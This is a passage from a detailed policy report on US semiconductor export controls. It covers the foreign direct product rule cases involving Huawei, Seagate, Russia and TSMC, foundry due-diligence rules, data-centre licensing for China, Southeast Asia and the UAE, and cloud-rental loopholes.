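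The companies disagreed about hard drives, which are far less advanced than AI chips. Seagate believed its foreign-made drives were not the direct product of the specified American technology or equipment. BIS alleged that Seagate had considered only the last stage of manufacturing when it should have considered the whole process. Seagate's factories used laser inspection machines that BIS regarded as essential to production, which was enough for the rule to apply through the plant route.

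Seagate settled in April 2023 for $300 million, without a court ruling on the dispute. The company said it had believed the sales were lawful when it made them. The penalty was about 27% of the value of the sales, but BIS estimated that it was more than twice Seagate's profit on them.

The settlement showed other manufacturers that BIS would apply the rule to ordinary goods because of a testing machine used in making them. It did not clarify which machines count, and BIS had declined to list essential equipment in its questions and answers, so each producer had to judge for itself. The penalty could deter other suppliers, but it came a year and a half after the last sale, when Huawei already had the drives.

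### Russia: a whole country as the target

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS introduced one version of the FDP rule for all of Russia and a stricter one for the Russian military. It exempted shipments from countries that had promised similar controls. The first list had 32 countries: the members of the European Union plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A German company could follow German and EU rules without also applying for a US licence.

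The exemption gave governments a reason to join. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, so its phone and car manufacturers might have needed US licences for their Russian business. The government announced tighter controls of its own and obtained an exemption within about a week.

The controls quickly stopped the supply of chips designed in Russia. The Russian firms MCST and Baikal Electronics designed processors for government computers and relied on TSMC to make them. TSMC suspended its Russian business, and no Russian factory could make chips of the same generation. US officials said in mid-2022 that global semiconductor exports to Russia had fallen by about 90%.

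Imports then recovered. In January 2024 the Kyiv School of Economics and the Yermak–McFaul group, an international panel of sanctions experts, published a study of Russian customs records. It covered "battlefield goods", the types of products, including chips, that Western governments had identified as most important to Russian weapons. Russia imported $8.8 billion of these in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. Many came from companies based in the countries that had imposed the controls, through sellers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

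Studies of weapons found in Ukraine also suggest that Russia kept obtaining foreign components after February 2022, but they are weaker evidence than the customs records. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported that 27 Russian weapons and military systems contained at least 450 different foreign-made components, most of them from American companies. Russia had built most of these weapons before the invasion, so they showed its dependence on foreign parts but not whether the new controls had failed. The Kyiv researchers later examined a list of about 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons and attributed 72% of them to American companies. A manufacturer's nationality does not show when a part reached Russia or whether the manufacturer knew.

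A typical part in a Russian missile is a microcontroller or power chip that costs a few dollars and is also used in washing machines and cars. Distributors sell such parts by the million, and a buyer in Hong Kong can resell a box of them without the manufacturer knowing. A wider FDP rule would not solve this, because chips made in Texas were already subject to the EAR and the difficulty was finding the resellers.

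The controls made supplies more expensive for Russia. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by an average of 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for buyers elsewhere. The increase is a burden for a country at war, but on a $5 part it adds little to the cost of a missile that costs over $1 million.

### Chinese chip designers and the limits of a performance test

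In October 2022 BIS applied the FDP rule to Chinese AI chips as a class. It added advanced computing and supercomputer versions of the rule, and widened the Entity List version to cover 28 organisations connected with Chinese supercomputing. A Chinese company could still design a chip as powerful as Nvidia's, but TSMC needed a licence to make it.

This control depended on a chip's specifications, which the designer could change. The first threshold covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Biren, a Shanghai company that had designed a very fast chip for TSMC to make, lowered the advertised data rate from 640 to 576 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. BIS dropped the data-rate test in October 2023. At the same time, it put Biren and 12 other Chinese organisations involved in advanced chips on the Entity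 List (BIS, 2025).

TSMC also had to know what it was making. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, may not be able to tell from a customer's design file how fast the finished chip will be, and some contracts forbid it to analyse the file. In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM, fast memory stacked close to the processor) as a warning sign. Below that number, the foundry had to rely mostly on what the customer told it.

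In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, then regarded as the most advanced AI processor in mass production by a Chinese company, and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Claims Journal cites an estimate by Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, that TSMC made nearly three million dies of this design and that they probably ended up with Huawei.

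Three million dies would be enough for up to three million single-die processors, or 1.5 million of the later Ascend 910C, which uses two dies. Some dies may have been faulty or gone unused, which would reduce the number of working processors. Even so, Huawei appears to have obtained a very large supply from the factory that had officially cut it off four years earlier.

Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that Sophgo also said it had given TSMC evidence that it had nothing to do with the Huawei investigation. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips of 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List.

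The case against TSMC is less clear. Under the Huawei version of the rule, BIS would have to show that TSMC knew, or ignored signs, that the dies were for Huawei. BIS could also argue from the advanced computing version, which depends on the chip's performance and its Chinese destination. Heim thought TSMC should not have made this design for any company headquartered in China.

By April 2025 the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC but had taken no public action. Claims Journal reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. If the maximum were $1 billion, the sales would have been worth about $500 million, or roughly $170 for each of three million dies. TSMC said it was cooperating and committed to obeying the law.

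### The due diligence rule for foundries

BIS responded in January 2025 by presuming that advanced logic chips exceed the performance limits and are meant for data centres. Before then, a foundry needed a licence only if it determined that a chip exceeded those limits. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the presumption covers logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, a three-dimensional type found in most advanced chips.

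The definition is broad enough to include phone and laptop processors. Foundries therefore needed a way to ship the many chips that have nothing to do with AI data centres. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes the three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **Trusted designer:** A designer that BIS has "approved", or that counts as "authorized", attests that the chip is below the performance limits.
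- **Foundry check:** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and verifies the number of transistors in the final product.
- **Packager check:** A packaging company that BIS has approved does the packaging and verifies the number.

In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the Korean journalist 이 (2026) gives the standard limit as 30 billion transistors. BIS chose the transistor count because it is easier to check than speed. A foundry can make a fair estimate of the count from the process it used and the size of the die. BIS had also found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, the level in its earlier warning sign, could meet the performance limit.

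The transistor count has to cover the finished package, since a designer could otherwise split a large chip into smaller ones. If a 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million transistors on a square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres has 22.5 billion, which is below the limit. A packaging company could then join two of these dies into a product with 45 billion, which is above it. A foundry that saw only the single die would have no reason to object.

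The rule was more lenient towards designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain US partner countries. Such a company could be "authorized" automatically if it had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country and gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS. From 13 April 2026 it also had to apply for approved status, and its authorization would end 180 days after it applied. The list of approved designers now includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek, but no company from mainland China.

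Chinese designers could still get chips made by passing the checks by foundries and packagers. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a source with direct knowledge who said that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If the account is right, some Chinese AI chip designers were still using a process of the same generation two years after the Sophgo discovery, presumably for chips with fewer transistors.

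### The narrower exceptions of November 2026

The November 2026 rule removed both checks for many designers. Morrison Foerster notes that the change depends on where the designer is or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. According to 이, it affects designers connected with countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, and those in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers now need approved status or a licence, even if the foundry has confirmed a low transistor count.

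The five additional countries are included because of the risk of front companies. A Chinese group could set up a design firm in Singapore, keep each chip below the transistor limit and order from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. The transistor count would be accurate but would not show who owned the design. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the change gave the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

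TSMC immediately told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, The Straits Times reports. Chinese designers would generally have to use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC also began to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, the United States and Europe.

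Samsung, which also makes chips for other companies, suspended some shipments too. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, summarises a Financial Times report that names two of Samsung's Chinese customers, Baidu's chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Samsung kept shipping some of their chips, and the size of the reduction is unknown.

The new rule also affects phone chips, because designers can no longer escape the presumption by showing that a product is not for AI. An industry source quoted in the same report expected Washington to approve most consumer phone chips but feared that waiting for licences would disrupt production. A genuine start-up in Singapore faces a similar delay. BIS has accepted a greater burden on ordinary trade in exchange for a test that does not depend on the customer's honesty about performance, although the foundry must still find out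 who the customer is.

### Chipmaking equipment and the allied exemptions

Stopping TSMC from serving Chinese designers does not help if Chinese factories can make the same chips. BIS therefore added the two equipment versions of the FDP rule in December 2024, one for the most sensitive machines going to any D:5 country or Macau and a broader one for organisations marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List. The law firm Covington counted 16 of these organisations at the start, including affiliates of SMIC.

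On paper, these versions of the rule cover almost every modern chipmaking tool, because a single chip inside a machine can be enough to bring it under the rule. Exemptions remove much of that coverage. Companies in 33 countries listed by BIS, including Japan and the Netherlands, can usually ship from their own country without a US licence. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list.

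The table shows how the exemptions Covington describes apply to equipment covered only by these two versions. "Intermediate" equipment is equipment under entry 3B993 of the control list, which can be used to make both advanced and older chips.

| Shipment to a Chinese factory | Most sensitive equipment, any factory | Intermediate equipment, footnote 5 factory | Most other covered equipment, footnote 5 factory |
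|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese company, from Japan | No US licence | No US licence | No US licence |
| Japanese company, from Malaysia | Licence, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls | Licence | No US licence |
| South Korean company, from South Korea | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | No US licence |
| Malaysian company, from Malaysia | Licence, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls | Licence | Licence |

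Companies with a Chinese parent do not get the exemptions for the most sensitive or intermediate equipment. A Japanese company shipping from Japan must still follow Japanese export law, which may require its own licence. The effect of the US rule on the most important foreign machines therefore depends on the Japanese and Dutch governments.

BIS accepted this because it needed those governments to cooperate on inspections and repairs. If Washington had claimed authority over exports by ASML and Tokyo Electron without the governments' agreement, it would have risked losing that cooperation and starting a legal dispute. The threat of the FDP rule may still have helped persuade the governments to adopt their own controls, though Japan and the Netherlands had begun to do so before December 2024.

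The equipment controls also came late. SEMI, the industry's trade association, estimated that Chinese factories spent almost $50 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than two-fifths of the world total. Much of it was for older chips, but some machines can also be used for advanced ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that China was funding domestic toolmakers and building alternative factories in response to the earlier controls.

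### Why the results differed

The rule worked fastest when one or two foreign companies made something the target could not replace. To stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, BIS only had to convince TSMC, not inspect thousands of shipments. But having few suppliers is not enough by itself, because the fewer there are, the more the last one gains by continuing to sell. There were only three makers of hard drives, and when two of them withdrew, Seagate could take all of Huawei's business.

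It also matters whether the supplier can recognise the customer from the product. A processor designed by HiSilicon was plainly for Huawei, whereas a microcontroller could be for anyone. Even a custom design can mislead if someone else places the order, as Sophgo's chip shows. The Sophgo case differed from 2020 mainly in the name on the order, since TSMC was the supplier both times and Huawei was apparently the final user in both.

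Allied governments helped most in controlling production. In the Russian case, dozens of them adopted similar rules, and direct sales to Russia fell quickly. Their cooperation did much less to limit resale from countries outside the group, most importantly China, which could supply both Western parts and its own substitutes.

Domestic substitutes mainly affected how long the rule's effects lasted. Huawei had SMIC, which took almost three years to supply a competitive phone chip. Russia had no comparable factory, so its processor designers fared worse than Huawei, even though its arms makers could still buy simple parts. These cases are too few and too different to show how much each factor contributed.

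Controls on advanced AI chips resemble both the Huawei and the Russian cases. Very few factories can make these chips, so BIS has strong control over who may have them produced. But once Nvidia's chips are in servers, they are standard goods that pass through manufacturers, resellers and data centre owners in many countries, and a foundry's checks on who designed a chip cannot show who will use it.

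## Which data centre hardware needs a licence, and for whom

Whether a finished AI server needs a licence depends mostly on where it is going and where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS has changed its rules on both points several times since October 2022. One of those changes, the AI Diffusion Rule, stayed in the regulations for almost two years, but BIS never enforced it.

### What "exporting a data centre" means

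US law has no export licence for a data centre as a whole. The EAR apply to goods, software and technology, not to a building constructed abroad. The exports are the chips, servers, software and technical data that go into the data centre. Each has its own classification, so a project can need a licence for its servers but not for its chillers.

Some exports involve no shipment. An engineer in California who emails unpublished server designs to a contractor in Malaysia has exported technology. A manual that anyone can download from the manufacturer's website is published information, which is outside the EAR.

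| Part of the data centre | Usual treatment under the EAR |
|---|---|
| AI chips, and the boards and servers containing them | Entries 3A090 and 4A090: licence for many destinations and buyers |
| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | Entry 3A090.c: licence for D:5 countries and Macau |
| Software and unpublished technology for making advanced chips and servers | Generally the same as the hardware |
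| Ordinary servers, storage and network switches | Lower-level computer, telecoms or encryption entries: no licence for most countries |
| Transformers, generators, batteries, chillers and pumps | Mostly EAR99: no licence for most countries |

A seller cannot avoid the first row by classifying an AI server as an encryption product. The encryption entries have paragraphs, marked ".z", for equipment that contains an advanced chip, and BIS treats this equipment like the chip itself.

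For China, even items in the last two rows can need a licence. Since October 2022 BIS has required one for any item subject to the EAR if the supplier knows it is for a Chinese "supercomputer". This means a system that can perform 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within about 1,180 cubic metres. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit calculations a second, so 1,500 of them in a hall that size would meet the definition. A pump for that hall's cooling system could then need a licence, although a supplier could send the same pump to a hotel in Shanghai without one.

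A ban on whole facilities would apply to a project whatever equipment it contained. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres in the United States. Their bill, which has not become law, would reportedly also ban exports of computing infrastructure to countries without comparable AI safeguards. Whether a sale could go ahead would then depend on the foreign country's AI laws, and even a trustworthy buyer in a country without those laws could not qualify.

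### From Chinese territory to Chinese companies

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. It covered Nvidia's two best data centre chips of the time, the A100 and the H100. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which put it below one of the rule's two limits.

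The rule also had a geographical gap. A Chinese group could buy H100s for its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, as long as the seller had no reason to think the chips would continue to China.

BIS dealt with both problems in October 2023, in a rule that took effect on 17 November. The rule replaced the data-rate limit with a test of "performance density", the chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip designed for data centres is now in the top tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it is in the top tier. Without the density test, a designer could split a powerful processor into several small chips, each below 4,800, for the customer to connect.

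The 2023 rule kept the licence requirement for all of China, as the National Law Review noted, and extended it to most other countries in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Shipments to Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates now needed licences, while those to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil did not.

The headquarters test closed the geographical gap by requiring a licence for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they wanted to use the chips. The test extends up the chain of ownership to the ultimate parent, so a Malaysian company owned by a Singaporean holding company that belongs to a Shanghai group is treated as Chinese. An American company's data centre in Shanghai still needs a licence because of its location.

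### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for top-tier chips to the whole world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's two aims as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors and giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The rule divided countries into three groups.

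- Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could receive chips without a quota. Buyers there could use a licence exception if their ultimate parent was also in the group or in the United States.
- For D:5 countries and Macau, BIS kept the presumption of denial.
- All other countries, including India, Poland, Malaysia and the UAE, had a national allowance of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027.

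Each country's allowance was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per company per year, about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards it. A university or a small cloud company in Poland could therefore still buy chips after larger buyers had used up the national allowance.

Larger buyers could apply for trusted status. The idea came from a programme that BIS had opened to data centres in October 2024, in which officials vetted an operator once and suppliers could then ship to it without individual licences. The Diffusion Rule split this into two kinds of "validated end user":

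- A "universal" validated end user had to have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country. It could build in many countries with a single approval, but had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. American companies also had to keep half in the United States.
- A "national" validated end user needed a separate approval for each country. By the end of 2027 it could have had the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s there.

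An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could thus have placed 70,000 in Malaysia and 250,000 across the whole middle group. The percentages were meant to keep most of the world's advanced computing power in the United States and allied countries while letting American companies expand abroad.

Chipmakers objected to the rule, as did governments in the middle group. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The text stayed in the regulations, however, so a worldwide licence requirement formally remained, and exporters had to work out from a press release which parts still applied.

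### H200s for China

The administration meanwhile began to allow some sales to China. In 2025 it blocked exports of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for Chinese customers, and then agreed to license them in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 it offered case-by-case review for chips about as powerful as the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance.

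The January rule's two performance limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, fit the chips it was meant to cover. AMD's MI325X is just under them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 is well above them, with a TPP of about 36,000. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a manufacturer cannot design a new chip for the Chinese market to stay under the limits.

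To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify a series of facts, which the text in the Federal Register (2026) sets out in detail. The main ones are these:

- Sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity from chips meant for American users.
- The total computing power of the product exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of what US customers have received since it went on sale.
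- An independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no listed company will have remote access to them.
- The buyer has described its physical security and how it checks its own customers.
- The exporter has given BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

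The 50% limit applies to each product separately and rises as US shipments grow. A manufacturer that has shipped 600,000 H200s to US customers can export up to 300,000 to China and Macau. The calculation leaves out newer chips such as the B200, so the limit does not mean that China can have half as much computing power as the United States.

Another condition bars cloud companies and their customers from transferring the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the exporter has not disclosed to BIS. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese customer from publishing a model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. BIS could easily find a public release, but proving which chips the developer had used for training would be harder.

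BIS can check some of the conditions more easily than others. A laboratory can measure a chip, and Nvidia's sales records show how many chips the company has shipped, but much of the information about users comes from the Chinese buyer through the exporter.

### The guidance of May 2026

The unenforced Diffusion Rule had left it unclear whether Chinese companies abroad still needed a licence for top-tier chips. The rule had moved the headquarters test for those chips to a different section of the EAR, making it part of the new worldwide licence requirement. After BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, some companies asked whether the headquarters test still applied. If it didn't, a Chinese company could have bought Nvidia's best chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

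On 31 May 2026, a year after the decision not to enforce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test still applied in every destination outside the United States because it was older than the Diffusion Rule.

Data centre operators that were otherwise following the rules could keep using, storing and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice". This spared operators from shutting down but did not excuse past sales. The guidance directed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* took this as a possible sign of more enforcement and advised exporters to review their recent transactions. The law firm also thought industry-wide confusion could have caused accidental violations.

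### Five more countries in November 2026

The November 2026 rule formally removed the worldwide licence requirement. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule restored the earlier requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A company in one of these five countries now needs a licence for advanced chips even if it has no connection to China. For most other countries outside the D groups, such as Japan, Germany and Chile, the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement.

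The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the five countries because it considered the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules.

Export rules normally come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) after consultation with other departments, but this one was not entirely the bureau's own work. It was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

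Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the five-country requirement. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, provided the company supplying or transferring the hardware files the required reports with BIS. The reports show officials where the chips went.

The exemption does not extend to companies from allied countries. A Japanese cloud company needs a licence to equip a site in Johor, while an American competitor there does not. The practical reason is that US officials can more easily investigate a company headquartered in the United States. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in Southeast Asia, at least until BIS has dealt with their competitors' applications.

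### How a large campus in Abu Dhabi won approval

Licensing each shipment separately is awkward for a campus that will take years to build and use hundreds of thousands of chips. The Diffusion Rule would have handled such projects through validated status. After withdrawing the rule, the administration made agreements with individual governments and then issued licences to named companies. The UAE later received a special arrangement.

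In May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the US attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, an Emirati AI company, would lead the project with American partners, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. On the campus, G42 is building a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

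If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1 gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 chips. That is ten times the number of H100s in the Diffusion Rule's national allowance, and the newer chips are much faster. A preliminary agreement in 2025 allowed the UAE to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. In return, the UAE promised to protect American technology from diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

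The agreement did not itself authorise any shipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 7% of Stargate UAE's planned capacity.

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring these licences for selected companies. It moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, whose members can use more licence exceptions. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only A:5 country outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate their controls. BIS did not give Saudi Arabia the same treatment.

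Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* notes that the rule treats advanced computing separately, so AI hardware cannot go to the UAE freely, despite the impression some press reports gave. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a system that approves companies individually. The approved parties include the Emirati government, G42, its cloud company Core42, and American companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

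Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises sellers to confirm that the recipient and every end user are on the list. A supplier can therefore send servers to G42 for OpenAI's use without a licence. If G42 wanted them for an unlisted company, the supplier could not rely on G42's approval alone. MGX, an Emirati investment company, still needs licences, though the Commerce Department has promised to review its applications favourably. Sellers must also keep checking for prohibited uses. The November controls on renting apply in Abu Dhabi as they do elsewhere.

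In December 2026 G42's subsidiary Khazna announced that it had finished two buildings in the first part of the campus, with a combined capacity of 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before regular operation. In October, G42 had still expected the 200 megawatts to be operating by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that capacity is enough for about 100,000 chips, but the buildings' completion does not show how many have arrived.

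The approvals are controversial because G42 might serve Chinese customers. Officials who worried about this could object to each sale when it came up for a licence. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for such debate within the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren also raised a conflict of interest, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump cryptocurrency company.

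### The Johor sale and four variations

In the Johor example, a data centre company with a Shanghai parent is buying AI servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, and the servers are subject to the EAR. The manufacturer now needs a licence both because the servers are going to Malaysia and because the buyer is Chinese under the headquarters test. The second reason also applied before November 2026.

The manufacturer has to apply for the licence because it is making the shipment. BIS will probably refuse, since Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China face a presumption of denial under the January 2026 policy. The Shanghai parent might have a better chance of getting similar chips for a site in China, if an exporter shipped them from the United States and met all the conditions for H200-class chips.

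The table starts with this sale and then changes the parent, the site or both. It covers only cases where the data centre will not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies and no other prohibited use or user is involved.

| Site | Ultimate parent | Licence enforced just before 19 November 2026? | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | Shanghai | Yes, because of the parent | Yes, because of the parent and the site |
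| Johor | United States | No | No, but the supplier must report |
| Johor | Singapore | No | Yes, because of the site |
| Japan | Shanghai | Yes, because of the parent | Yes, because of the parent |
| Japan | Singapore | No | No |

The November rule affects the Singaporean company in Johor most. The company does not face the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers, but its supplier has to apply for a licence and wait for a decision. Moving the site to Japan would remove the licence requirement for the Singaporean company but change nothing for the Chinese one.

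These results depend on who the ultimate parent is. If the Singaporean parent were a front for a company in Beijing, the sale in Japan would also have needed a licence. BIS has no application to examine for that site, so the main safeguard is the seller's knowledge of the ownership.

### Refusing chips or selling them under conditions

The case for refusing chips to Chinese companies is that an AI chip has no fixed use and the seller cannot take it back. A licence can forbid military use, but a Chinese company can comply with that condition while training a commercial model that the army later finds useful. If US officials learn after two years that the buyer broke its promises, they can stop future deliveries, but the chips already delivered will keep working.

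Refusing licences is most effective if Chinese manufacturers cannot make enough good chips. Each imported H200 then adds to the computing power available in China, because Huawei and other domestic suppliers would sell everything they could make anyway. On this view, the 50% limit is far too generous. An exporter that used an allowance of 300,000 H200s would deliver about 4.7 billion TPP, nearly 400 times the 12 million TPP at which the November rule begins to restrict renting to Chinese companies.

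Supporters of conditional sales argue that if sales were refused, Chinese companies could buy from Huawei, rent computing power abroad or turn to smugglers, and BIS would learn little about any of these. With a licence application, BIS gets the buyer's name, a list of cloud customers and a tested product. They also argue that sales pay for American research, keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software, and deprive Huawei of customers and the experience of serving them.

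Supporters of this approach can also point out that the United States keeps its best chips. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, so an American developer with the same number of chips would still have a large advantage. BIS made a similar argument in January, describing the conditions as a way to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed US capabilities.

Both arguments depend on how many comparable chips China could make or obtain without legal sales. If the number is large, refusing to license H200 exports costs American companies revenue and achieves little. If it is small, the extra computing power is worth much more to Chinese developers than the information in a licence application is worth to BIS. The number can change with each new generation of Chinese chips, so a policy that was right in 2023 may be wrong a few years later.

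The conditions on chip performance and total sales are fairly easy to verify, but they do not prevent misuse. The conditions meant to prevent misuse depend on information from the buyer. Conditional sales are therefore a reasonable way to limit how much computing power China gets from American companies, but they give the US only weak control over what Chinese companies do with it.

The conditions are more likely to work in Abu Dhabi, because American companies are to operate much of the equipment and the Emirati government wants further deliveries. The threat to stop supplying chips is stronger there while the campus is mostly unbuilt, but it will weaken as the buildings fill up.

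## How renting computing power came to need a licence

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can still use one over the internet. Until November 2026 this was usually legal, even for thousands of chips at once. The EAR regulate the movement of goods, software and technology, but a cloud customer receives only the results of a calculation.

### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion, which is a written answer to a question about how the rules apply. The agency concluded that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If a researcher in Beijing sends data to a server in Singapore and gets an answer back, the server's owner has shipped nothing to China, so there is no export to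 license.

BIS treated software in much the same way. As Wiley explains, a company could let foreign customers run a program on its American server without exporting the program, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

No export rule singled out AI chips in 2009. The opinions became much more important in October 2022, when BIS stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but left them free to rent the same chips abroad. A year later BIS asked for public comments on whether to control such access, but made no rule at the time.

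Some cloud contracts could still be illegal despite the opinions. In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier could need a licence to send chips to a cloud company if the supplier knew that the company would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese-headquartered customers, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning depended on the model's purpose, which a chip supplier rarely knows, and it did not affect ordinary commercial customers.

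### INF Tech's chips in Indonesia

The Wall Street Journal described one such commercial customer in November 2025. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and scientific research, was to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker partly owned by China's Inspur. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each, 2,304 in total, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat then provided the computing power to INF Tech.

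Each step could be lawful under the rules BIS was enforcing at the time. Indonesia was not yet one of the countries to which such exports needed a licence, and Indosat was not headquartered in China. INF Tech was, but it bought no hardware. If it had ordered the same racks for the same building in its own name, the seller would have needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused.

Much larger companies used the same arrangement. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how firms such as Singapore's Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology groups.

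### The Remote Access Security Act

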